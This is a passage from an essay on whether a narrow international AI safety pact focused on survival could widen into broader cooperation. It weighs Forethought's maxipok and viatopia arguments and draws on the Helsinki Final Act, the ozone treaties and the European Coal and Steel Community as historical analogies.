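The probability of survival may be much lower than 0.8. MacAskill cites forecasts that put the chance of human extinction this century at about 4 per cent (from the prediction site Metaculus) and 1 per cent (from a survey of people with strong forecasting records). He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16 per cent for all existential catastrophes. Seth Herd replied that an AI risk below 10 per cent is not credible and that people who study the problem longest tend to be the most pessimistic. Another commenter answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field and stay in it. Nobody can settle this by checking forecasters' records, because few questions about the distant future have been resolved.

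Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, went much further in Tremlett's symposium. He put the risk that superintelligence wipes out life on Earth this century at about 90 per cent unless governments enforce a global moratorium. If the chance of survival is 0.1 and the value of the future given survival is also 0.1, equal improvements to either bring equal gains. A moratorium that raised the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.5 would be worthwhile even if it made the surviving future almost 80 per cent less valuable. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

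Another reply is that many bad surviving futures, such as permanent global tyranny, count as existential catastrophes, so a follower of maxipok would try to prevent them too. Forethought uses a narrower definition in its arithmetic, counting a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a worthless future, a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0.05 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0.15. On the narrow test, where only the worthless future counts as a catastrophe, the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the expected value given survival is 0.1. If anything below 0.1 counts as a catastrophe, the chance of survival is only 40 per cent and the expected value given survival is 0.15. The possible futures and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but the broader definition treats the future worth 0.05 as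 a failure to survive rather than as survival with a poor outcome.

This wider definition makes maxipok more plausible but gives less support to a treaty that covers only extinction. If permanent rule by one company or government counts as a catastrophe, negotiators who want to prevent catastrophe have to consider who will control AI, which is one of the questions a survival-only pact leaves out.

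### Whether survivors will correct course

People who survive may be able to improve a poor future later. If they are certain to turn a future worth 0.1 into one worth 0.9, the only loss from stopping at survival is in the years before they do so. If they have an even chance, the expected value given survival is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. When the probability of survival is 0.3, this is the case in the bottom row of the table, where improving survival brings the larger gain. Being confident that survivors can improve the future later is therefore a good reason to put survival first.

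In the discussion of MacAskill's post, Michael Dickens suggested that a civilisation that survived superintelligent AI could use it to remove later threats to its existence. But he counted a civilisation as surviving AI only if it was also governed fairly, so that nobody could use the technology to set up a permanent dictatorship. His optimism therefore applies to a pact that prevents such a dictatorship, which a limit on training runs might not do.

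Repair also needs people who want to change the settlement and have the power to do it. An unfair settlement tends to give power to those who benefit from it, and the veto rules that protect an existing pact would help them resist change. If improvements fade, as Mogensen worries, unjust institutions might fade too. But that might take centuries, and AI enforcement could prevent it.

Negotiators can make later corrections easier without agreeing on what needs correcting. MacAskill and Assadi suggest clauses that make major treaties lapse unless their members renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. A lapse clause would be dangerous for a training limit, since one government could let the limit expire at the worst moment. Drafters could instead keep the limit in force and require regular renewal only for the council's wider powers.

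### Viatopia

Aiming only at survival may achieve too little, but aiming at an ideal society has often gone badly. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming between the two, at a halfway stage where society is heading towards a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will keep her options open. The proposal also differs from what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Forethought argues that many urgent problems will arrive at once during a rapid transition to superintelligence, and that choosing between them will require some idea of where society is going.

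Forethought's provisional list of what a society needs, whatever its goals, includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Washington and Beijing could support all of these out of self-interest. The list also includes conditions for choosing a direction well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and letting better arguments win, which would be much harder to agree on. A government that censors criticism is unlikely to promise open debate, and either government might see a call to share power as an attempt to weaken it. In Tremlett's symposium, the AI researcher Tyler John described efforts to steer the long-term future, in deliberately cynical terms, as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values.

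Commenters on *What Sort of Post-Superintelligence Society Should We Aim For?*, a repost of Forethought's essay, discussed whether competitive markets could lead to a good future if governments taxed harmful side effects and broke up monopolies. One pointed out that even a perfectly working market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which can be true of an outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. Reaching a fair outcome may take large transfers of wealth, and the rivals would have to agree on those too.

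Rivals could more plausibly accept parts of viatopia that leave each free to pursue its own values, such as a ban on seizing space resources or a promise not to use AI to overthrow each other's governments. Such terms would keep more futures open without deciding which is best. But they would give citizens of each country no new way to challenge their own rulers.

Agreeing on a procedure would go further than agreeing only on survival. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which set up a lasting process for making decisions and left room for experiment. But the delegates already shared many political ideas, and their compromises protected slavery. Americans abolished it by amending the constitution after a civil war.

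## The Helsinki Final Act: did détente widen into human rights?

On 1 August 1975, the leaders of thirty-three European states, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act, a statement of how their governments would treat one another. It was the high point of détente, when the communist East and the capitalist West tried to relax tensions and make war less likely. The signatories disagreed about elections, property and religion, but none of them wanted another war over Europe's frontiers. They also promised to respect human rights. Citizens in the East organised around that promise, and fourteen years later the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell.

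Supporters of the floor claim can cite the Helsinki Final Act as a security agreement that widened to include human rights. Whether they are right depends on how the human rights promise got into the text and how much it contributed to the events of 1989.

### What each side wanted

*The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993) traces the idea of a conference to 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a fifty-year security treaty among European states, with the United States as an observer. Western governments rejected this as an attempt to replace NATO. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev revived the idea in 1966, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, formally proposed a conference in 1969.

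Moscow wanted other countries to accept the frontiers and governments it had established in Central and Eastern Europe during and after the Second World War. It also wanted Western trade and technology. According to the American diplomat Warren Zimmermann, whom Fry cites, Brezhnev knew that the stagnant Soviet economy could not give Eastern Europeans what they wanted. He risked letting them turn to the West for it, within a framework he hoped would keep their contacts under control.

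The American government expected little from the conference. Henry Kissinger, who directed much of American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, was ready to trade a strong position there for Soviet concessions on subjects he cared about more, such as arms. Western Europeans, and West Germans above all, wanted to lower the barriers dividing the continent. When NATO accepted the idea of a conference in December 1969, it asked for progress first on Berlin and on relations between the two German states. It also suggested that the conference discuss freer movement of people, ideas and information.

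Much of the bargaining took place before the delegates met. In 1970, West Germany and the Soviet Union signed a treaty agreeing to regard all European frontiers as inviolable. In 1971, the four powers that had occupied Berlin agreed to ease movement between West Berlin and West Germany. In May 1972, Nixon agreed that the United States would attend the conference, and in exchange Brezhnev agreed to talks on reducing troops in Europe.

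West Germany had therefore conceded much of the substance on frontiers before the conference opened in November 1972. The West could still offer a public endorsement by every government at the conference, which mattered a great deal to Brezhnev. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Brezhnev looked forward to the publicity he would receive when the Soviet public learned that the post-war boundaries were settled. The historian John Lewis Gaddis cites this recollection in a passage quoted in the New World Encyclopedia's *Helsinki Accords*.

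In *The Final Act* (2018), a history of the diplomacy, Michael Cotey Morgan stresses that governments on both sides came to the conference looking for legitimacy. He also thinks Western diplomats gained more from the negotiations than their critics realised. Brezhnev wanted a summit soon, while the Western Europeans could wait for better terms.

The hardest bargaining over frontiers was over wording. A briefing paper in the Ford Library explains that Soviet negotiators were anxious for an unambiguous principle that frontiers were inviolable. Western governments agreed that nobody should attack a frontier but insisted that this did not mean formally recognizing the existing ones. West Germany, which still hoped for reunification, demanded a sentence allowing states to change frontiers peacefully. The delegates eventually put that sentence under the separate principle of sovereign equality.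 Sadigbayli (2022) reviews this drafting history in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act* and concludes that the overall purpose was to keep frontiers stable by prohibiting force.

Fry reports that the Soviet side gave way on human contacts soon after the West accepted the inviolability of frontiers. The West still had leverage after conceding first because the conference decided everything by consensus. Any Western government could refuse the complete text and deprive Brezhnev of his summit.

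The Soviet negotiators also seem to have thought that their concessions would have few consequences. John Maresca, one of the American negotiators, believed that junior Western diplomats wore them down by arguing over small differences between adjectives. Moscow apparently inferred from the diplomats' low rank that Western governments would soon forget the concessions. Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* that Stalin had accepted fine words about liberated Europe at Yalta in 1945 and then ignored them, so his successors had reason to expect that they could do the same.

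### What the governments signed

The delegates sorted their proposals into "baskets". The first contained ten principles for relations between states, along with military measures to build confidence. Governments would give at least 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops. The second basket covered trade, science and the environment, and the third covered human contacts, information, culture and education.

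The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) produced its *Final Act* in 1975. In the third principle, the signatories regard one another's frontiers as inviolable and promise not to attack them. In the seventh, they promise to respect human rights, "including the freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief", and confirm the right of individuals to know their rights and act upon them. In the first, they accept that every state may join an alliance or stay out of one. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, calls this the "Hamlet Clause".

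A government accused of breaking the seventh principle could point to the sixth, which forbids intervention in a state's internal affairs. The drafters of the Final Act left this conflict open by declaring all ten principles equally important. *The Helsinki Effect*, a 2001 book by the political scientist Daniel Thomas, is the best-known study of what the Act did. LeBlanc recalls in his review that most people in 1975 assumed non-intervention would take precedence. Governments had adopted many human rights texts since 1948, and authoritarian rulers had usually managed to dismiss complaints as foreign interference.

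They also left open what human rights were. Western governments mostly meant civil and political freedoms, such as free speech. Communist governments gave more weight to social and economic rights, such as the right to work, which the text also mentioned. This was what Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, except that the parties disagreed about what the words required as well as the reasons for them.

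The third basket was more concrete. Governments promised to handle applications from divided families quickly, charge moderate fees and let people apply again after a refusal. They agreed that applying would not change anyone's rights, which mattered to people who feared punishment for asking to leave. Journalists would get visas more easily, and more foreign newspapers would be on sale. But the promises were cautiously worded. States would "examine favourably" a request to marry a foreigner and simplify exit procedures "gradually".

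The Final Act was not a treaty, and it had no court or penalties. Its human rights clauses were shallow by Downs and colleagues' definition, since a government that had read them as rhetoric had little reason to change its behavior. However, the signatories also accepted two duties that looked like formalities. Each would publish the text at home and make it known as widely as possible, and all would meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how well they had carried it out.

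### How the promises acquired supporters

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Act contributed directly to the fall of communism by changing the agenda of East-West relations and giving the opponents of communist rule a common platform. The process began with the Act's publication in the East. Fry writes that newspapers and other media there made the text familiar to millions of people. The Center for History and New Media says that each Eastern European country published it, and that this created a promise of wide reform. The governments had wanted to advertise the clause on frontiers, but publishing the Act also let their citizens read the rest of it.

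In 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others announced in Moscow that they would monitor how well the Soviet Union kept its promises under the Helsinki Final Act. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. They compared the government's conduct with its commitments and did not call for its overthrow. By early 1977, Orlov's group had published nineteen reports on subjects such as religious freedom, divided families and the rights of national minorities. The authorities could still arrest the monitors, but that meant punishing people for holding the state to a document its own leader had signed.

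About three hundred people in Czechoslovakia launched Charter 77 in January 1977, with the playwright Václav Havel as one of their spokesmen. Their founding declaration cited the Final Act and the two United Nations covenants on human rights, which had come into force in Czechoslovakia in 1976. The covenants were binding treaties, so the signatories could have cited them even without the Final Act. But the Final Act also gave them an audience, because the thirty-four other governments that had signed it would soon meet to discuss the same promises.

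Activists also found allies abroad. Less than a month after the summit, Soviet dissidents and Jewish activists urged visiting members of the US Congress to hold Moscow to its commitments. Most American politicians had regarded the Act as a minor part of détente. In June 1976, over the objections of President Ford's White House, Congress created a commission of 21 legislators and officials to monitor compliance. Private organisations followed, including Helsinki Watch in New York. Osnos, in *Would You Believe*, traces Human Rights Watch to that group.

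In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, the historian Sarah Snyder treats all these people as one network and argues that activists across several countries made human rights in the East a central subject of diplomacy. A complaint about a prisoner in Ukraine could pass from a local group to foreign journalists in Moscow, then to the commission in Washington, and finally to a conference where a Soviet ambassador had to answer it. Governments that ignored their own citizens still wanted trade and arms agreements with the governments that took up those citizens' cases.

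This process resembles Ernst Haas's theory of spillover more than Rawls's account of growing trust, although Haas did not have dissidents in mind. The demand for more came largely from people who had documented that their governments were breaking their promises.

Governments punished the monitors severely. Soviet police arrested Orlov and other leading activists in early 1977. He received seven years in a labour camp, where in 1980 the authorities put him in solitary confinement for six months for protesting about his conditions. They imprisoned or exiled most of the Ukrainian group, and sent some activists from other places to psychiatric hospitals. Charter 77's signatories lost their jobs. Orlov's group disbanded in September 1982, when only three members were still free to work in Moscow.

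Repression brought the monitors publicity in the West, which strengthened President Carter's wish to put human rights at the centre of American policy. But this was little help to the prisoners at the time. An observer assessing the Final Act in 1982 would probably have concluded that its human rights clauses had failed.

### What the review meetings added

The first review meeting, in Belgrade, had some effect before it opened. Fry reports that Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from about 1,150 people a month in 1976 to about 1,800 just before the meeting. Czechoslovakia declared an amnesty for people who had left after 1968 and settled 13 of 20 outstanding American cases about divided families with children. These concessions were small and easy to reverse, but the governments evidently did not want to arrive without any.

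At a preparatory meeting that summer, Soviet delegates wanted to discuss future proposals instead of past conduct, a tactic that Senator Claiborne Pell called an attempt to "escape forward". Western delegates secured a full review of what governments had done and a rule that the main meeting could not close until everyone had agreed on a final document and on the time and place of another meeting.

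The main meeting, which ran from October 1977 to March 1978, produced little else. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, named individual prisoners and the governments that held them. His Soviet counterpart threatened to break up the meeting and accused the United States of interfering. Delegates discussed more than ninety proposals and adopted none. The head of the Swiss delegation called Belgrade 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure. The final document recorded that the governments had met and disagreed, and that they would meet again in Madrid in 1980.

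Soviet delegates also attacked unemployment and racial discrimination in the United States. Fry points out that by doing so they accepted that one state could ask another to account for how it treated its own people. Eastern delegates criticised the United States for not ratifying the two United Nations covenants. Carter then sent the covenants to the Senate, and his administration announced new work on housing, education and employment.

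Linking security to human rights also held back progress on military security, however. At Belgrade, Yugoslavia, Romania and Sweden proposed a working group on military confidence-building. The Soviet Union showed little interest, and NATO governments argued that it would be wrong to advance on military security without equal progress on human rights. The proposal failed. This did not lead to war, but people who warn against attaching wider aims to an urgent safety measure are worried about this kind of delay.

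The Madrid review meeting lasted from November 1980 to September 1983. During that time, Poland's communist government imposed martial law and banned the independent trade union Solidarity. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 51,000 people in 1979 to little more than 1,000 in 1983, so the review did not prevent governments from becoming more repressive. The delegates nevertheless agreed on new promises, including a right to form trade unions and a commitment to decide cases of divided families normally within six months. They also agreed to hold a conference on military security in Stockholm, which the Soviet side wanted, and meetings on human rights in Ottawa and on human contacts in Bern, which the West wanted. The Ottawa and Bern meetings both ended without an agreed document.

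The Stockholm conference succeeded in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow. When the next review opened in Vienna that November, the Soviet foreign minister proposed holding a human rights conference in Moscow. Several Western governments would agree only if Soviet conduct improved. Over the next two years, the Soviet Union released many political prisoners, stopped jamming foreign radio stations and allowed more people to emigrate. The West agreed to the conference in January 1989, as part of a much stronger set of commitments.

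| Subject | Final Act, 1975 | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Military exercises | Notice 21 days ahead, above 25,000 troops | Notice 42 days ahead, from 13,000 troops, with inspections on the ground (Stockholm, 1986) |
| Leaving a country | Simplify exit procedures "gradually" | Respect everyone's right to leave any country (Vienna, 1989) |
| Complaints about human rights | Exchange views at review meetings | Answer other states' questions and meet them to discuss cases (Vienna, 1989) |
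| Elections | No commitment to free elections | Hold free elections at reasonable intervals (Copenhagen, 1990) |
| Outside experts | No provision | Ten states can send experts without the consent of the state concerned (Moscow, 1991) |

At the Moscow conference, governments also declared that human rights commitments were a legitimate concern of all participating states and not solely an internal affair. Their declaration settled the old conflict between the sixth principle (non-intervention in internal affairs) and the seventh (respect for human rights) in favour of human rights.

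The consensus rule did not prevent any of this, although Fry acknowledges that it restricted decisions to the lowest common denominator. The rule sometimes widened the agenda. In 1975, for instance, Malta used its veto to insist on a declaration about the Mediterranean that few others had wanted. The law of the least ambitious program assumes that states do not link one measure to another, but they linked measures constantly at Helsinki and the meetings that followed.

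The dates in the table are a reason for caution, though, because the most demanding commitments came after Gorbachev took office, and the last two came after communist governments had begun to fall. The review meetings gave reformers a place to make new promises and gave foreign governments a way to ask for them, but they do not explain why reformers came to power.

### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

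The loudest critics of the Final Act in 1975, including the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, thought that the West had endorsed Soviet control of Eastern Europe, including the absorption of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, in return for human rights promises that nobody would keep. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial telling President Ford, "Jerry, Don't Go". Ford replied that the United States had never recognised the annexation of the Baltic states and was not doing so by signing. Kissinger also played down the importance of the human rights clauses.

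The critics had understood Soviet intentions. Badalassi, introducing a collection of historical studies of the conference, writes that the conference originated in a Soviet wish to freeze the political and territorial situation. But the Final Act did not stop Germany from reuniting in 1990 or the Baltic states from regaining independence in 1991, and West Germany's sentence about peaceful change expressly allowed changes made by agreement. Any extra legitimacy the 1975 signatures gave communist governments did not last long. Dobrynin recalled that the Act gradually became "a manifesto of the dissident and liberal movement".

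The manifesto's influence is harder to establish. Communist economies were already declining by the late 1970s, and Fried explains that Western loans and technology could not make up for the reforms that rulers were afraid to attempt. In *The End of the Cold War*, Blanton lists internal reform, economic disparity and diplomacy among the competing explanations for the Soviet retreat. He also warns against "retrospective determinism", treating an outcome as inevitable because it happened.

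In Poland, a committee that defended persecuted workers organised the country's first Helsinki monitoring group in 1979 and helped to form Solidarity in 1980. The union had grown out of strikes over prices and working conditions as well as appeals to human rights, and the government suppressed it in December 1981. In 1989, the government negotiated with Solidarity and lost an election to it. The Final Act was in force both times, but the state of the economy and Soviet policy had changed. Gorbachev was no longer prepared to keep Eastern European governments in power by force.

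The Act was therefore not enough to bring about the change and may not have determined when it came, but it could still have affected who was ready to take over. When the Czechoslovak government gave way in late 1989, it faced an opposition whose leaders had spent twelve years in Charter 77, and Havel became president within weeks. Without that network, the same economic crisis might have led to a more chaotic or violent transfer of power.

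Thomas does not present Helsinki as the only cause of the political changes of 1989. In his chapter *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999), he sets out to trace how human rights norms and activist networks contributed to them, and he says the effect was deeper in some countries than in others. This is more defensible than the familiar claim that the Act's human rights provisions brought down the Soviet empire by themselves. Fried, who admires the Act, likewise writes that it did not cause the end of communist rule but may have accelerated the trends that led to it.

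The activists may also have influenced Gorbachev. Snyder credits the Helsinki network with helping to improve human rights practices in the Soviet Union. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West so that he could spend less on weapons, and Western governments kept telling him that political prisoners and restrictions on emigration stood in the way. The Final Act's separate contribution was small if they would have said this without it, but the Vienna meeting suggests it was larger, because the review gave them a definite list of promises to cite and a Moscow conference they could withhold.

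### A wide bargain from the start

Even if Thomas is right about 1989, it does not follow that agreement on survival alone leads to deeper cooperation. A minimal agreement in 1975 would have covered only frontiers, the use of force and notice of military manoeuvres. The Final Act also covered human rights, family visits, newspapers and trade. Western governments put these wider aims into the first text, so they did not grow out of years of cooperation under the security clauses. Moscow accepted them because it wanted the clause on frontiers.

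Invented numbers help to explain the bargain. Suppose that Moscow gained 10 from a public endorsement of the frontiers, while Western governments lost 3 because of anger at home. Western governments would have refused an agreement on frontiers alone, but human rights clauses worth 5 to them turned their loss into a gain of 2. If Moscow believed there was a one-in-ten chance that the clauses would cause trouble and make it lose 40, it expected to lose 4 from them and still gain 6 overall. Both sides expected to gain from the agreement, so they signed it.

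In this example, an agreement limited to security was never possible, because one side had no reason to accept it. The bargain also depended on Moscow underestimating the risk of serious trouble. If it had put that risk above one in four, it would have refused the whole package, including the clause on frontiers and the promise about human rights.

Western Europe held out for a full bargain at Helsinki and roughly got one, so the case is evidence about *q*, the chance of wider agreement without a narrow pact. It gives some support to the view that wider terms are within reach at the outset. It is much weaker evidence about whether a pact confined to security would have widened later.

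The separate talks on reducing troops in Europe, which opened in Vienna in October 1973, give a rough idea of what a narrower approach might have produced. They dealt only with military forces and ended in 1989 without an agreement, so leaving out human rights did not make them quick or successful. The contrast does not prove that breadth explains why Helsinki produced an agreement, because cutting armies is harder than signing declarations.

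The treaties before the conference are better evidence for the floor claim. West Germany's 1970 treaty was largely about renouncing force and accepting existing frontiers. It made a broader conference easier to hold, and a broader agreement followed five years later. But trust was not the only reason for this progress. NATO would attend only if there was a settlement over Berlin, so the Soviet Union had to make concessions there to get the conference it wanted.

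The review meetings support a more limited version of the claim that agreement on survival leads to deeper cooperation. After 1975, governments made vague promises more precise and added subjects such as trade unions and elections. A weak commitment to a wider aim can become stronger if the members must publish the agreement and return to it on fixed dates. Each meeting also gave the West something new to trade, such as a conference in Stockholm or Moscow, so it still had leverage after signing in 1975.

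This is a reason to include wider aims in the first text of an AI pact, even if the wording is weak. A sentence recognising that people everywhere should share in the benefits of AI would require little of the United States and China when they signed. If they also had to publish the pact and report on that promise every two years, unions and smaller countries could cite it, which they could not do if the pact mentioned only training runs and chips.

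But the same tactic may be less likely to work again. Soviet leaders accepted the human rights clauses because they expected them to be harmless. The Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse closely and has good reason to be more suspicious of such clauses. Helsinki's monitors also needed journalists, foreign allies and enough time to meet before the police arrived. A government with modern surveillance could find a similar group much sooner.

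### The commitments since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke the Final Act's central promises, on force and frontiers. Russia had already annexed Crimea in 2014. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, it demanded that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership, although it had inherited the commitment to let every state choose its own alliances. After nearly fifty years of meetings, Russia still treated the clause on frontiers as what Rawls calls a modus vivendi, and did not respect it once it thought it could gain by force.

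The conference became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), in the 1990s, and its consensus rule later let Russia block decisions. Russia refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine in March 2022 and later prevented Estonia from taking the chair for 2024. In 2023 it also withdrew from the exchange of military information, which undid much of what governments had built on the confidence-building measures of 1975.

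The procedure governments agreed on in Moscow in 1991 still worked because it does not need consensus. In March 2022, forty-five states, with Ukraine's support, used it to appoint experts, who reported the next month that Russian forces had shown clear patterns of violating the laws of war. That July, a group of states used the same procedure to investigate repression inside Russia. The reports created a record for courts and governments to use but did not oblige Russia to do anything.

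The wider commitments have lasted best where other institutions support them. Poland, the Czech Republic and the Baltic states hold competitive elections, and their citizens can take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia left that court's jurisdiction in 2022. In January 2023, a Moscow court ordered the closure of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which activists had refounded in 1989 after arrests forced the original members to stop in 1982.

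## Treaties that widened and treaties that stopped

The Helsinki Final Act included wider aims from the start, so we can learn little from it about what happens when an agreement begins narrowly. Three other agreements did begin narrowly, and two of them widened. In 1985, governments promised to protect the ozone layer without promising any cuts in the chemicals that threatened it, but the ozone treaties now cover nearly a hundred chemicals. In 1951, six European countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to make another war between France and Germany impossible, and that agreement led to the European Union. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground, but a ban on all nuclear tests is still not in force.

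Some later additions only tightened the rules against the original danger, while others introduced new aims, such as fairness between rich and poor members.

### Ozone

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In the mid-1970s, the chemists Sherry Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could deplete the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2018). As a remedy, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity.

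The Vienna Convention of March 1985 avoided this quarrel. Governments agreed to cooperate in research and to take "appropriate" measures if they found that an activity was harming the ozone layer, but they did not have to control any chemical (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Even then, Japan thought that governments should wait for more research before deciding whether to continue work on a CFC protocol, and that each country should choose its own controls (declarations reprinted in *The Ozone Treaties*).

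Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer that opened over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which developed countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. The Vienna conference deserves some credit, because it had passed a resolution giving negotiators a mandate to work on a protocol. But the hole would probably have brought governments together anyway, so the convention is only modest evidence that a weak first agreement makes a stronger one more likely.

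Governments have changed the protocol at eight meetings since then. The table lists the main changes, with deadlines for developed countries. HCFCs and HFCs are replacements for CFCs. HCFCs do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs do none.

| Meeting | Main changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000; add other chemicals; create a fund | Stricter, with help for poorer countries |
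| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996; add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide | Stricter |
| Montreal, 1997 | Require licences for imports and exports | Stricter |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limit production of HCFCs; add another chemical | Stricter |
| Montreal, 2007 | Bring forward the end of HCFCs | Stricter |
| Kigali, 2016 | Phase down HFCs | New aim of limiting climate change |

Members add a chemical by amending the protocol, and an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it. To speed up cuts to a chemical already listed, they can use a quicker procedure called adjustment, which binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notice. Members must first try for consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. If 120 developing and 40 developed countries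 voted, the developing countries could supply the 107 votes needed, but the adjustment would still fail without support from at least 21 developed countries.

A single government therefore cannot veto stricter limits, although it can withdraw from the protocol. A similar procedure could keep a limit on AI training runs up to date, if Washington and Beijing accepted majority voting.

Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments do not negotiate these assessments, so a reluctant delegation cannot weaken the findings before the meeting. The technical panel draws many of its members from industry and can advise which replacements work in a hospital freezer or a fire extinguisher.

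Substitutes also changed what companies wanted. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986. A company that expects to sell the replacement can gain from a ban on the old product, especially if the ban binds its competitors. Each cut in CFCs enlarged the market for substitutes, which made the next cut cheaper.

Developing countries posed a harder problem. The 1987 text gave them ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year. Within that limit, China and India, with about two billion people between them, could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. Both refused to join without financial help. In 1990, richer governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Developed and developing countries have equal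 numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Fairness here served the minimum goal of protecting the ozone layer. Richer countries paid because they could not achieve that goal without China and India, and they paid only for the cost of restraint. Washington worried about setting a precedent for climate change, and the decision establishing the fund stated that it did not prejudge arrangements on other environmental problems. In return, developing countries had to accept obligations. IANS's *India highlights commitment to Montreal protocol at OEWG48* (2026) notes that they follow different timetables from developed countries, but that both groups have binding and measurable commitments.

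The Kigali Amendment is the best example of a treaty taking on a new aim. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and companies adopted them largely because the protocol was phasing out CFCs. In 2009, some island states proposed controlling HFCs. Other governments objected that the ozone treaties were the wrong place to address climate change, and agreement took seven years. India and several Gulf countries got a later timetable. Members will reduce their use of HFCs by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). This fits Ernst Haas's theory of spillover, since governments took on a new task after their solution to the old one caused a different problem.

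The Montreal Protocol's original, narrower rules may still do more for the climate than the Kigali Amendment, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites estimates that the original rules will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, compared with 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100 for the amendment. So an agreement can do a lot of good outside its stated purpose before anyone formally widens it.

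Some governments now want the protocol to serve development as well. Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, calls for cold storage for farmers' harvests and reliable refrigeration for vaccines in KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes a shift from replacing refrigerants to a broader approach that includes access to cooling. But money has been scarce. The technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, but allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that governments settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million.

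The protocol also does not control some threats to ozone itself. An annex to the 1985 convention already listed nitrous oxide, much of which comes from fertiliser, among substances that could affect the ozone layer. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* shows campaigners still asking governments to act on it more than forty years later. Farmers have no substitute for fertiliser as convenient as the new refrigerants were for manufacturers. In November 2025, negotiators also failed to agree on chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

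### European integration

In May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and West German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Armies needed both materials, and France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870. Schuman said the plan would make another war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined France and West Germany in signing the treaty in 1951.

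Cooperation later spread to many other subjects. In 1957, the six governments agreed to create a common market and to cooperate on atomic energy. They began to support farm prices together in the 1960s, and the enlarged Community set up a fund for poorer regions in 1975. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union and a plan for a single currency. Some of these new aims involved moving money between countries.

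The Coal and Steel Community was probably never a minimal agreement. It covered only two industries, but cooperation within them was very deep. The High Authority could give companies binding orders, fine them and tax their production, and a court settled disputes. Schuman also presented the plan as the first step towards a European federation, so avoiding war was not the founders' only goal.

The treaty also included distributive terms from the beginning. Efficient mines in West Germany and the Netherlands paid a levy to support weaker ones in Belgium. The High Authority could help retrain workers who lost their jobs and could lend money for workers' housing. Each government also had reasons to sign that had little to do with survival. The historian Alan Milward stressed that France needed German coal for its steel mills, while West Germany wanted to escape the controls the Allies had imposed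 on its heavy industry.

The six governments agreed on much more than the United States and China do. All were democracies that relied on American aid and military protection, and Christian Democrats were influential in most of them. They had recently been enemies, but their values did not conflict in the way that makes a survival-only agreement attractive.

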